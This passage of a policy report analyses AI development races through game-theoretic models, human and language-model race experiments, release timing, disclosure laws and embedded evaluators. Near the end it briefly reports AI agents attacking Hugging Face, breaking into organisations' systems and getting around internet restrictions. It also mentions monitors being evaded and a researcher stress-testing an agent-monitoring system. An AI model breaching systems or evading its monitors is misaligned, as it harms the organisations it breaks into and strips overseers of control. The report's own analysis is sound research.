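The laggard's choice depends on enmity and on how likely its most powerful version is to settle the race. Stafford and colleagues multiply the two and find three ranges, provided that weaker versions carry little risk and the most powerful ones carry a moderate amount:

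| Enmity × chance of settling the race | Laggard | Two level states | More dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Waits | Wait | Neither |
| Middle | Waits | Use the weaker version | Level race |
| High | Gambles | Use the weaker version | One state behind |

When the rivalry is bitter, a laggard cuts corners on safety because it can't match the front-runner any other way. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a system it understands better, so the danger falls. The front-runner may also take more risk against such a laggard, to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Letting a bitter rival catch up may therefore reduce the danger, though a clear lead is safer when the rivalry is milder.

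Stafford and colleagues expect an end to secrecy to have mixed effects. If leaks or spying brought two hostile states level, they would be more careful than if one were behind. But a laggard that had been too weak to compete might learn just enough to gamble. A state that expects to lose its secrets also has a reason to exploit its advantage quickly.

They also find that safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one example with low enmity, both states use their most powerful version at every stage if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard holds back. Above 20%, the front-runner also holds back until its rival catches up or it masters the technology. Cutting the risk from just over 20% to just under 17% would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh don't find this effect, because in their model faster safety progress lets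 firms advance faster at no risk. Safety research may therefore help most when it makes a slower path more profitable, rather than just making a reckless one somewhat safer.

### Pausing from behind

The forum post *pause from behind losing heroically* gives the laggard the opposite role, arguing that one with no chance of winning should stop first and prove to the front-runner that it has stopped. The front-runner can then pause too without risking its lead and use the time to make its system safer, which makes the laggard more likely to survive even though it still loses the race.

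For this pause to work, the laggard must be unable to catch up at current speeds, and the front-runner must not be about to slow down enough to be overtaken. The laggard must also prefer living under the winner to a takeover by AI, and must gain nothing from finishing second. The front-runner must be able to tell if the laggard restarts, and must be sure that it would still win if both restarted. Finally, no new approach that would let the laggard win may appear during the pause.

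A laggard may have reason to stop even if the front-runner is unlikely to pause in response. If there is a 20% chance that the front-runner will pause, and a pause would cut the risk of a takeover by ten percentage points, stopping lowers the risk by two points. The laggard loses nothing by stopping only if it has no chance of winning. Suppose that surviving as the winner is worth 1, surviving as the loser 0.5 and a takeover 0, and that the risk is 30% unless the front-runner pauses. Stopping is then worth 0.36 to the laggard, so it should keep racing if its chance of winning is above about 3%. If the front-runner were certain to pause in response, that threshold would rise to about 14%. A front-runner that promises in advance to match a pause therefore gives a laggard a much better reason to stop.

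In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms keep earning profits, so second place is worth something. In the example with a lead of 0.1, the laggard does better by pacing from behind (a payoff of 0.400) than by racing (0.345), but does best by catching up while the front-runner waits (0.469). The front-runner does best if both pace at once. Commercial developers are probably more like these firms than like the losers in the forum post, so a laggard would want something in return for staying behind.

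*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the front-runner shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps to the pact out of self-interest, with nobody to enforce it. But if the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact can prevent a race only when the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small.

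Hidden models are less of a problem for a pause from behind if the lead is large. If the laggard restarts in secret and the front-runner notices after four months, a six-month lead has shrunk to two months, assuming that both progress at the same speed. A three-month lead would already be gone. The laggard could make the pause safer for the front-runner by giving up some of its computing power, which would slow any secret restart.

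The post's author mostly abandoned the argument in May 2026, because progress might not be smooth enough for the laggard to know it had lost, and a short pause seemed far from enough to make such a system safe.

Another forum post, *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, objects to pausing in general. It argues that nobody can know how likely a rival is to cheat in secret, so each side must prepare for the worst and will therefore race. But the chance that racing ends in disaster is also unknown, and preparing for that worst case favours caution. The objection is stronger when a rival could finish before anyone noticed its cheating, because it would then be too late to respond.

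### Disagreement about the threshold and the risk

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, but real developers have no agreed way to measure it. Suppose two firms are level and face a hazard of 0.8, and one believes the threshold is 0.06 higher than the other does. If the optimistic firm keeps pace with its own estimate, the cautious firm believes they are both 0.06 above the threshold. Waiting isn't worthwhile beyond 0.05, so the cautious firm races. A disagreement equal to 0.12 periods of safety progress is enough to end the pacing. Even though both firms have been honest, the cautious firm can't distinguish the other's optimism from cheating.

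The firms also agree on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold. If instead one believes the hazard is 0.4 and the other believes it is 0.9, the sceptic values racing at 0.417 and pacing at 0.4, so it races no matter how quickly its rival would notice. The worried firm then races too, because 0.9 is still below the upper cutoff. If new evidence raised the sceptic's estimate to 0.6, the two could pace, but only if the lag were at most 0.09. The sceptic sets that limit, since its rival would tolerate a lag of 0.61. Evidence that convinces a sceptic of the danger can therefore matter as much as being able to see the sceptic's internal models.

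When there are more than two developers, hidden progress by any of them matters, because a single firm above the threshold puts them all at risk. The most secretive developer could therefore undo an arrangement that the others would keep. A pause by the developers behind the leader would likewise require all of them to stop. Stafford and colleagues find that three states can be safest when two are tied for the lead and the third is behind, if enmity and the third state's capability are both intermediate. Results for two rivals may therefore be a poor guide to which gaps are dangerous when there are more developers.

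In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a cheating firm keeps its extra lead for good because the rival can only match its speed. If rivals could learn from a released AI system and close the gap within months, cheating would be less valuable and the firms could tolerate a longer lag. A developer could respond by delaying release, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it earns nothing from secret progress until release.

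## What experiments and laboratories' conduct show

Researchers have tested how people and language models respond to a rival in a simulated AI race. AI companies' conduct is also evidence, though most of it has more than one explanation.

### People in a simulated race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online, matched them in pairs and asked each to play a company in a technology race. Of the 471 people they recruited, 340 finished. They reported the results in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

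In each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also immediately earned a player 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

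Only the winner risked losing everything earned in the race, and the risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If it was 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Before each new choice, players could see what both sides had done in the last round and how far each had advanced.

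| Maximum risk | Players | Safe choices from round two on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 36.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 44.2% |
| 90% | 136 | 43.6% |

People played no more safely at 90% than at 60%, contrary to Domingos and Han's prediction. Players' appetite for risk, measured before the race with a choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played either. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The 10% group played less cautiously, but the difference is not statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and risk appetite.

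The prize rule may explain why a 90% risk had so little effect. In a nine-round race, the average length under the rules, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who never did would finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that player would face only a 10% risk of a setback and would expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for each of two players who were always safe and tied. Even the smallest lead decides the winner, as in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, so people might behave more cautiously in a race where luck also matters.

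Players responded to each other. Among players who had chosen Safe in the last round, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 times as high if their rival had chosen Unsafe in that round. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Acceleration therefore looks like a strategic complement here, which is the condition under which a visible slowdown can also slow a rival.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that people gamble when they fall behind, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice. When the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated association is slightly negative. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that people copy a reckless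 rival than that they gamble when behind. Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns are associations and don't prove cause.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the same game against copies of themselves (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, people chose Safe 44% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 83% of the time, compared with 78% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 67% for Claude Opus 5 and 46% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 17% to 27%.

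Models with similar averages could be responding to different things. Opus 5 almost always acted unsafely when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, a far sharper response to risk than people showed. Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict each population's next choice. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 51% for Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano.

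People's choices also differed from the theory's predictions. Pham and colleagues rebuilt an evolutionary model of the game, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. At its standard settings, the model predicts Unsafe choices 99% of the time at the low risk, 98% at the middle risk and 2% at the high risk. People chose Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. Domingos and Han could match the human results more closely only by assuming that payoffs barely affected which strategies players copied.

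The researchers then ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two small OpenAI models:

| Players in the race | GPT-5-nano, Safe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, Safe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.8% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 13.0% |
| 5 | 78.1% | 16.0% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of rivals grew, although theories of crowded races predict this. The experiment is a poor test of them because the payoffs in each round and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players. There were also only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

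GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was ahead or tied for the lead. When the researchers instructed it to act as an executive with a high appetite for risk, it instead chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Unsafe choices also put a player ahead, so this reversal doesn't show that leading made the model reckless. Across the models that received the full range of these instructions, moving from the most cautious executive to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

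It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may do much better, but the researchers didn't report the same test for them.

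### What the experiments leave out

In both experiments, players could always see their rival's past moves but not the current one. Because this never varied, the results can't show whether disclosure makes a race safer. Players also couldn't commit themselves beyond a single round. Huck and Müller's experiment did vary how well the second mover could see the first mover's choice, but it involved no race and no danger.

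The race game also leaves out the shared danger that gives developers in most race models a reason to hold back, because a setback harms only the winner and players lose nothing from a reckless rival's setback. Someone risking a few pounds for twenty minutes also differs from a company with investors, a board and several thousand employees. At most, the results make it plausible that decision-makers copy a rival's last move when they can see it.

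### How to recognise leader-follower play

Evidence of leader-follower play in the industry would be a visible move that is hard to undo, followed by a rival doing something it would not otherwise have done. The timing also has to rule out a common cause, since two companies may speed up in the same month because new processors have arrived, or stop in the same month because their models have started to misbehave in similar ways.

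A true first mover acts before its rival and chooses its action because it expects the rival's response. A clear response shows only that the rival moved second. Outsiders rarely see the first company's reasoning, so it is much easier to show that companies react to each other than that one of them is leading.

### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into a score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Since February 2024, the top position has changed 17 times, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

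This looks like a series of rapid responses, but many of the changes are between models from the same company. The scores that Epoch AI published in July 2026 give this sequence of leaders from August 2025:

| Released | Model | Developer | Score | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 61 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.5 | 42 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.4 | 23 |
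| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.7 | 56 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 | 28 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.9 | 49 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.3 | Still leading in early June |

The leading model changed six times, but the leading company changed only twice, when Google overtook OpenAI in November and OpenAI retook the lead in December. The differences between successive leaders' scores are small compared with the uncertainty in them, and the ranges overlap in every case. In the data Epoch AI published in May, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 and led for two weeks from 19 February, but in the July data it scored 155.1 and never led. Revising the index can therefore add or remove lead changes from months earlier.

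The lead can change often even if companies don't respond to rivals. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or nearly two points every seven weeks. A company that kept up with this trend and ignored its competitors would often take the lead by releasing its next model.

The change in December 2025 is the strongest case of a real response. Google's release was visible and hard to reverse. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" that month. OpenAI moved resources away from planned products to compete with Gemini and released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro.

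But OpenAI could hardly have built a new model from scratch in that time, since pretraining alone took Microsoft 38 days for MAI-Base-2. OpenAI could have released a nearly finished model sooner than planned, or assigned more people to finishing it. The release dates alone can't show that it did either, because GPT-5.2 came 28 days after GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.4 also came 28 days after GPT-5.3 Codex. The case for a response therefore depends on the Code Red, which shows that OpenAI's management reacted to Google but not how much sooner the model came out.

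### The lag of open models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The average gap in score was 8 points, which would be about seven months of progress at the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, so the lag depends on how one measures it. It also varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyberattack and defence capabilities in October 2026.

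One would expect a steady lag whether developers of open models learn from the closed models they see or work independently with less computing power. If they were mainly copying, the lag should shrink after closed developers reveal more about their methods. Overall, it had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That is weak evidence against the idea that disclosure quickly erases a lead, but nobody has matched changes in the lag to particular disclosures.

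Qi suggests that a slower company may also influence the front-runner. In his model, the slower company may give its AI system away to weaken the front-runner's hold on the market, and the front-runner releases earlier because it expects this. He offers this strategy as an explanation for Meta's open Llama models. Meta did not follow it consistently, since Epoch AI lists the company's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through an online interface.

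### Why releases come in clusters

In Qi's main model, companies choose when to release a system. The system becomes better and less harmful with time, but the company that releases first gets a larger share of the market. Each company's payoff is its system's quality multiplied by its market share, reduced for delay. Qi concludes that equal companies release at the same moment, much too early, and predicts that real releases will come in clusters.

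Qi's own example casts doubt on this. The first company to release gets 70% of the market and the other gets 30%. Quality after t periods is 1 − exp(−t), and each company discounts the future at 10% a period. A company without competitors would wait 2.40 periods. Qi has both competitors releasing after 0.38 periods, which gives each half the market and a payoff of about 0.15. But a company that let its rival go first and waited until 2.40 would get about 0.21, because its system would be nearly three times as good, which more than makes up for its smaller share. This suggests that one company releases early and the other much later. Qi reaches a similar conclusion for unequal companies, where the faster one releases first and the slower one waits longer.

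Qi cites as evidence of clustering four models released "within six days" in November 2025 by xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the dates he gives run from 12 to 24 November. Epoch AI's list contains a tighter group, with Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba, OpenAI and DeepSeek all releasing models in the nine days from 16 to 24 April 2026. Some bunching will happen by chance when this many developers update their models every few months, and holidays and industry events cause more.

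There is a slightly stronger hint that OpenAI's and Anthropic's release dates are not independent. From August 2025 to April 2026, OpenAI made six main releases and Anthropic released four versions of Opus. Two of the four came within two days of an OpenAI release, including Opus 4.6, which came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex. If Anthropic had chosen its dates at random, the chance of at least two falling that close to an OpenAI release would have been about 7%. This figure makes the pattern look stronger than it is, because the two-day limit was chosen after the dates were known.

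Even if the companies time their releases against each other, a same-day release is closer to simultaneous play than to leader-follower play. Neither company could have seen the other's results before deciding, although each might have heard rumours. The four-month lag of open models and the sequence in late 2025 fit a leader-follower pattern better, but both also fit a market where all developers are improving at a similar pace.

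### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Companies sometimes say in advance how they would respond to a rival. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

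The last condition limits how far standards could fall. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a similar system with safeguards that rate 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 but not to 2. If every developer had the same rule, one reckless company could lead all the others to weaken their safeguards to just above its own level, but no further.

The clause could also discourage recklessness, because a developer tempted to cut its safeguards to compete better should expect a smaller advantage if OpenAI may cut its own in return. This works only if the developer believes OpenAI would use the clause and cares about the result. OpenAI would have to announce its decision and the reason for it, so using the clause would give outsiders unusually clear evidence of one company responding to another.

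In February 2026, Anthropic made its policy depend more on what rivals do. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped an earlier promise to pause development or delay release if safety measures fell behind capabilities. Qi reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors continued. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

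In game-theoretic terms, Anthropic gave up a promise to stop first and kept the option of stopping when its position allowed. The invented safety race between two laboratories gives a reason for this, because each does better if the other commits first. Qi calls the revision "a direct empirical confirmation" that voluntary commitments fail under pressure. That is too strong for a single case, and he doesn't measure competitive pressure before and after the revision. The explanation suggests that Anthropic's leaders didn't expect rivals to follow them, but it doesn't show that rivals never would.

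A condition about leads also matters less when leads are short. If the median model stays on top for seven weeks, few developers will ever be clearly far enough ahead to stop. No Anthropic model was alone at the top of the July index between August 2025 and early June 2026. Anthropic may have had a larger lead in unreleased models, but then its rivals could not have known whether the condition applied.

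### The September pledges

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, the news agency ANI reported that month. Of all the safety moves in 2026, this exchange has the clearest link between one company's action and another's, because OpenAI's pledge came soon after Anthropic's and referred directly to it.

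The exchange is weaker as evidence of commitment, because a promise to admit evaluators commits a company to little until they start work. The two statements don't show that either company has let anyone in. Evaluators working in both companies, with access that management could not easily withdraw, would be stronger evidence. If Anthropic admitted them first and OpenAI followed on similar terms, that would be a good example of leader-follower play in safety.

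Even then, the companies might have acted for the same reason. Both had dealt with serious misbehaviour by their models that summer, and both wanted to reassure governments and investors. If a company without such incidents also adopted embedded evaluators, that would be better evidence of Anthropic's influence.

### Were the pauses responses to rivals?

OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's partial pause in training also came close together, but the companies' own incidents explain them better than competition does. According to its August technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within a month, it had warned about Astra and disclosed its pause. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, and the Axios article on its pause links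 the decision to unauthorised actions by Claude.

The order of the announcements is weak evidence of who influenced whom, because OpenAI had already decided to pause before it told the public. To show that Anthropic followed OpenAI, or the reverse, we would need to know when each company decided to stop and what it knew about the other at the time. OpenAI also restarted its largest run without publicly making the restart conditional on what anyone else did.

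A further pause in September fits the same explanation. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI attributed it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot.

Competition may still have affected how long the pauses lasted and how much the companies said about them. A company that has to stop for its own reasons loses less if its rivals stop too, so it has an incentive to publicise the dangers it has found. A rival with similar systems might also check them more carefully after reading about an incident. The rival would then be responding to new information about the risk rather than to the pause, but outsiders would have trouble telling which had prompted the checks.

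Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next frontier model may provide a better test of whether a visible slowdown can slow a rival. The delay is at least six weeks, and the median model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index for only slightly longer than that, so Anthropic could miss a turn in the lead. If another developer postponed its own run and named Anthropic's delay as the reason, that would be evidence that a slowdown can have this effect. If competitors kept to their schedules, Anthropic would have delayed its model without getting the response that makes moving first worthwhile in the safety race.

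## Who should be told, and what outside checks can add

A rival deciding whether to match a developer's slowdown needs to know that the slowdown is real, but it doesn't need the developer's benchmark scores or training methods. Disclosure can therefore do less harm if the developer shares different information with the public, rivals, regulators and independent evaluators who test AI systems.

### Five kinds of information

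| Information | Who needs it for restraint to hold | Who could misuse it | What each could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Rivals that have agreed on a limit | Rivals that would copy the plan or speed up | Evaluators: full records. Rivals: whether the run is within the limit |
| Internal capability | Rivals pacing against the same threshold; regulators | Close rivals, and laggards looking for an approach that works | Evaluators and regulators: scores. Rivals: whether any model is over the threshold |
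| Safety spending | Rivals that slow down in return for it | Attackers, if it includes details of safeguards | Evaluators: accounts and computing records. Rivals and public: a rough share |
| Test result | Regulators, and rivals whose models may have the same flaw | Attackers, and rivals that can infer capability from it | Regulators: full results. Rivals: the warning. Public: a summary |
| Pause | Every rival, when it starts and when it ends | A rival that would use the time to overtake | Everyone: dates and conditions, which an evaluator confirms |

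News of a training run can make rivals hurry. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that details of a developer's computing could reveal a new run well before release. A visible shift of computing towards internal use might also push competitors to speed up their research. But if rivals have agreed to keep their runs below a certain size, each needs to know only that the others are under the limit.

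Disclosing internal capability is riskier, because rivals can become reckless when they learn they are nearly level. Suppose two laboratories have agreed to stay below 8 on some scale and stand at 6.8 and 7. If an evaluator reports only that both are below 8, neither learns how close the other is. The drawback is that a laboratory at 7 whose rival is at 2 won't learn that it has enough of a lead to take more care.

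There is a strong case for telling rivals about safety spending, since a commitment they can't see won't influence them. Revealing the total is fairly harmless, but revealing the details may not be. Charnock and colleagues argue that a developer can usually describe safely how it shapes a model's behaviour, but that describing the monitors that catch violations could help attackers evade them. Disclosure can also let companies cite a competitor's weaker arrangements to argue that their own are good enough.

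*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts, who favoured sharing broad conclusions about risk widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Participants also suggested legal protection for anyone who reports a danger before there is a fix, because fear of a lawsuit can discourage reporting. They cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model for a neutral channel that companies could use if they don't want to report directly to a regulator.

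Openness is easiest to justify when a developer pauses. A rival determined to race benefits from the pause whether or not it knows about it, so secrecy gives the developer little protection. Secrecy also prevents a rival that is willing to stop from responding.

### Reports on internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose a regular report on the models a developer uses for sensitive internal work, such as AI research, producing training data or testing other models. The report would include publicly available models used this way, because a released model may still do safety-critical work inside the company. It would cover capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. For example, a developer would disclose what share of its computing for running models internally goes to these models, whether they work unsupervised for minutes or days, and roughly how many employees have access.

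Because the full list would be a burden, they pick out four questions to answer first:

- Which worrying behaviours does the developer watch for, and how would it respond?
- How far do internal models differ from public ones in important capabilities?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a summary and giving regulators or trusted evaluators the details. A new report would be due every 90 days, or sooner if the developer's use of internal models changed significantly. The public version would leave out figures that might intensify a race, such as processor hours. Leaving them out addresses that risk but doesn't build trust between developers. If a regulator knows that a company is holding back but can't tell anyone, the company's rivals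 still have to guess whether it is.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would also have trouble verifying the reports. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later use the written record against them. This seems optimistic in a short race, where a late penalty matters little compared with winning.

### What the law requires

By December 2026, California and the European Union had disclosure duties in force, and New York and Illinois were about to start theirs. The main duties are:

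| Law | What rivals can see | What only officials see |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since 1 January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time of release | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months; critical safety incidents, within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same two documents | The same summaries; critical safety incidents, within 72 hours |
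| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models, since August 2025 | Summaries of the safety framework and model report, where these help to limit risk | A full report on each model, normally by release; serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days |

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and submit the quarterly summaries, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York uses the same two thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the state's required frameworks and model reports as identical to California's.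 Both states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Neither state requires a developer to announce a training run, a pause or the amount it spends on safety. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer that uses a model only internally hasn't "deployed" it, so no public report is due. Giving the model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment either, so a developer can let evaluators in early without having to publish anything.

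New York's officials will learn about internal models sooner than rivals do, but not always before release. Large developers must file each summary within 30 days of the end of the quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so a summary of an assessment from early January might not arrive until the end of April. If a model went on sale within weeks of that assessment, as Astra did after OpenAI's warning, the state would receive the summary after the release.

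The summaries and incident reports are also exempt from New York's public records law. Officials may pass them to other government bodies, and from 2028 the state will publish anonymised, combined information about incidents once a year. A rival will learn almost nothing from this about whether a particular company is keeping a promise.

The RAISE Act may be more useful to a developer that wants to bind itself. If a large developer writes a promise of restraint into its published safety framework, the state can fine it for breaking that promise or for making a materially misleading statement about whether it complied. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with revenue above $500 million, a first fine would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its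 reasons within 30 days, so rivals might not learn for a month that it had dropped the promise.

The EU comes closest to requiring notice of a training run. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations, so officials may hear about a large run before it ends. Rivals don't receive the notice. Developers can also sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Those who sign are also asked to report how they have used a model to develop or test other models.

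Illinois' SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027, with requirements similar to California's plus an independent audit of compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Rivals should therefore be able to read the safety frameworks, while officials receive the incident reports. The audit could also give rivals an outsider's opinion on whether a developer did what it promised, which neither California nor New York offers, but only if they can read the conclusion. It would cover past conduct, so it would be less useful to a rival that needs to know what a developer is doing now.

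*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to manage risks and lets government check their claims, and concludes that California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation. The state passed laws in 2026 to certify AI auditors, but the full registry isn't due until 1 January 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*).

### Certifying a promise without revealing a position

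An embedded evaluator works inside a developer and has continuing access to its systems and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to allow this in September 2026. The evaluator could tell rivals whether the developer is keeping a promise without revealing how advanced the developer is.

Suppose two developers promise to keep every internal model below an agreed danger threshold. They agree in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed it. Each then gives an evaluator a list of its models, records of how it uses its processors, and the means to test any model on the list. The evaluator checks that the declared projects account for all the computing and runs the tests at short notice. On a fixed date each month, the evaluator publishes a statement saying either that the developer has kept its promise or that the evaluator can't confirm that it has.

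If the evaluator could publish only with the developer's consent, rivals couldn't tell a breach from a paperwork delay. A fixed publication date would let rivals treat a missing statement as bad news, so the developer would gain nothing by blocking it.

A yes-or-no statement reveals little if the thresholds are far apart. If rivals think a developer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, confirming that it is below 8 rules out only the top fifth. But if a paused developer fails when the threshold is 7 and passes once it rises to 7.5, rivals learn that it is between 7 and 7.5.

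In the earlier example where losing was worth −5, a side would hold back only if it was at least 71% sure that its rival would too. Suppose it starts out 60% sure, and an evaluator would catch 80% of breaches and never raise a false alarm. A clean report would make the side 88% sure, so it would hold back.

### What an evaluator needs to see, and how quickly

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide evaluators' access into three levels:

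- **AL1:** The evaluator can question the model and read its answers, and gets minimal background information. This might suit a minor update.
- **AL2:** The evaluator also sees some of the model's internal workings, can train it further on its own data, and gets substantial information about training data, safeguards and internal tests. This might suit a significant jump in capability.
- **AL3:** The evaluator has full access to the model's internal workings and comprehensive information. This might suit a model whose release depends on the result.

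AL1 is a weak basis for certifying that a model is below a threshold, because questions and answers alone can miss a capability that further training would bring out. Even AL3 covers only a model that the developer has handed over, so an evaluator could still be unaware of another model that the developer hadn't mentioned. To certify a promise about pace, the evaluator also needs a list of the developer's models and its computing records.

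Outside evaluators often have little time. The EU's Code calls for "appropriate" access and treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer evaluations are more thorough, but their findings are less current. If rivals must notice cheating within about a month, as in one of the earlier examples with hidden models, a 20-business-day evaluation takes nearly all of that time, and a report every 90 days comes far too late. If they have four months, either is fast enough.

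An embedded evaluator can work faster because it already knows the company's systems when a new model appears. In one small precedent, David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that he found several new weaknesses.

### Capture, leaks and undeclared projects

An evaluator that depends on a developer for money, access or future jobs may hesitate to report a breach. If there is a one in five chance that the evaluator in the example would cover up a breach, a clean report makes the rival 81% sure instead of 88%. The rival needs to be only 71% sure, so an imperfect evaluator can still be useful.

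Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought that an organisation shouldn't audit a developer it also provides services to. Jackson and colleagues also suggest research into assigning evaluators at random. Pooled funding would help too, because no single company could threaten to stop paying. New York will fund its oversight office this way, by charging each large developer a share of the costs.

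Stopping people from moving between the two sides will be harder, because few have the necessary expertise. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives developers' reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

Leaks are a risk even when everyone is honest. Charnock and colleagues warn in their paper on access that an evaluator working with several developers could accidentally pass know-how from one to another. Even the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words can reveal its size and design. Developers seem willing to take some of this risk, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its 2026 risk report.

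To limit leaks, a developer can keep the model on its own servers, give evaluators accounts that expire, and show them only what their task requires. These precautions protect files, but they are less effective at preventing evaluators from revealing what they remember. Using a separate evaluation team for each developer would help, although the teams would then have to apply the same standard.

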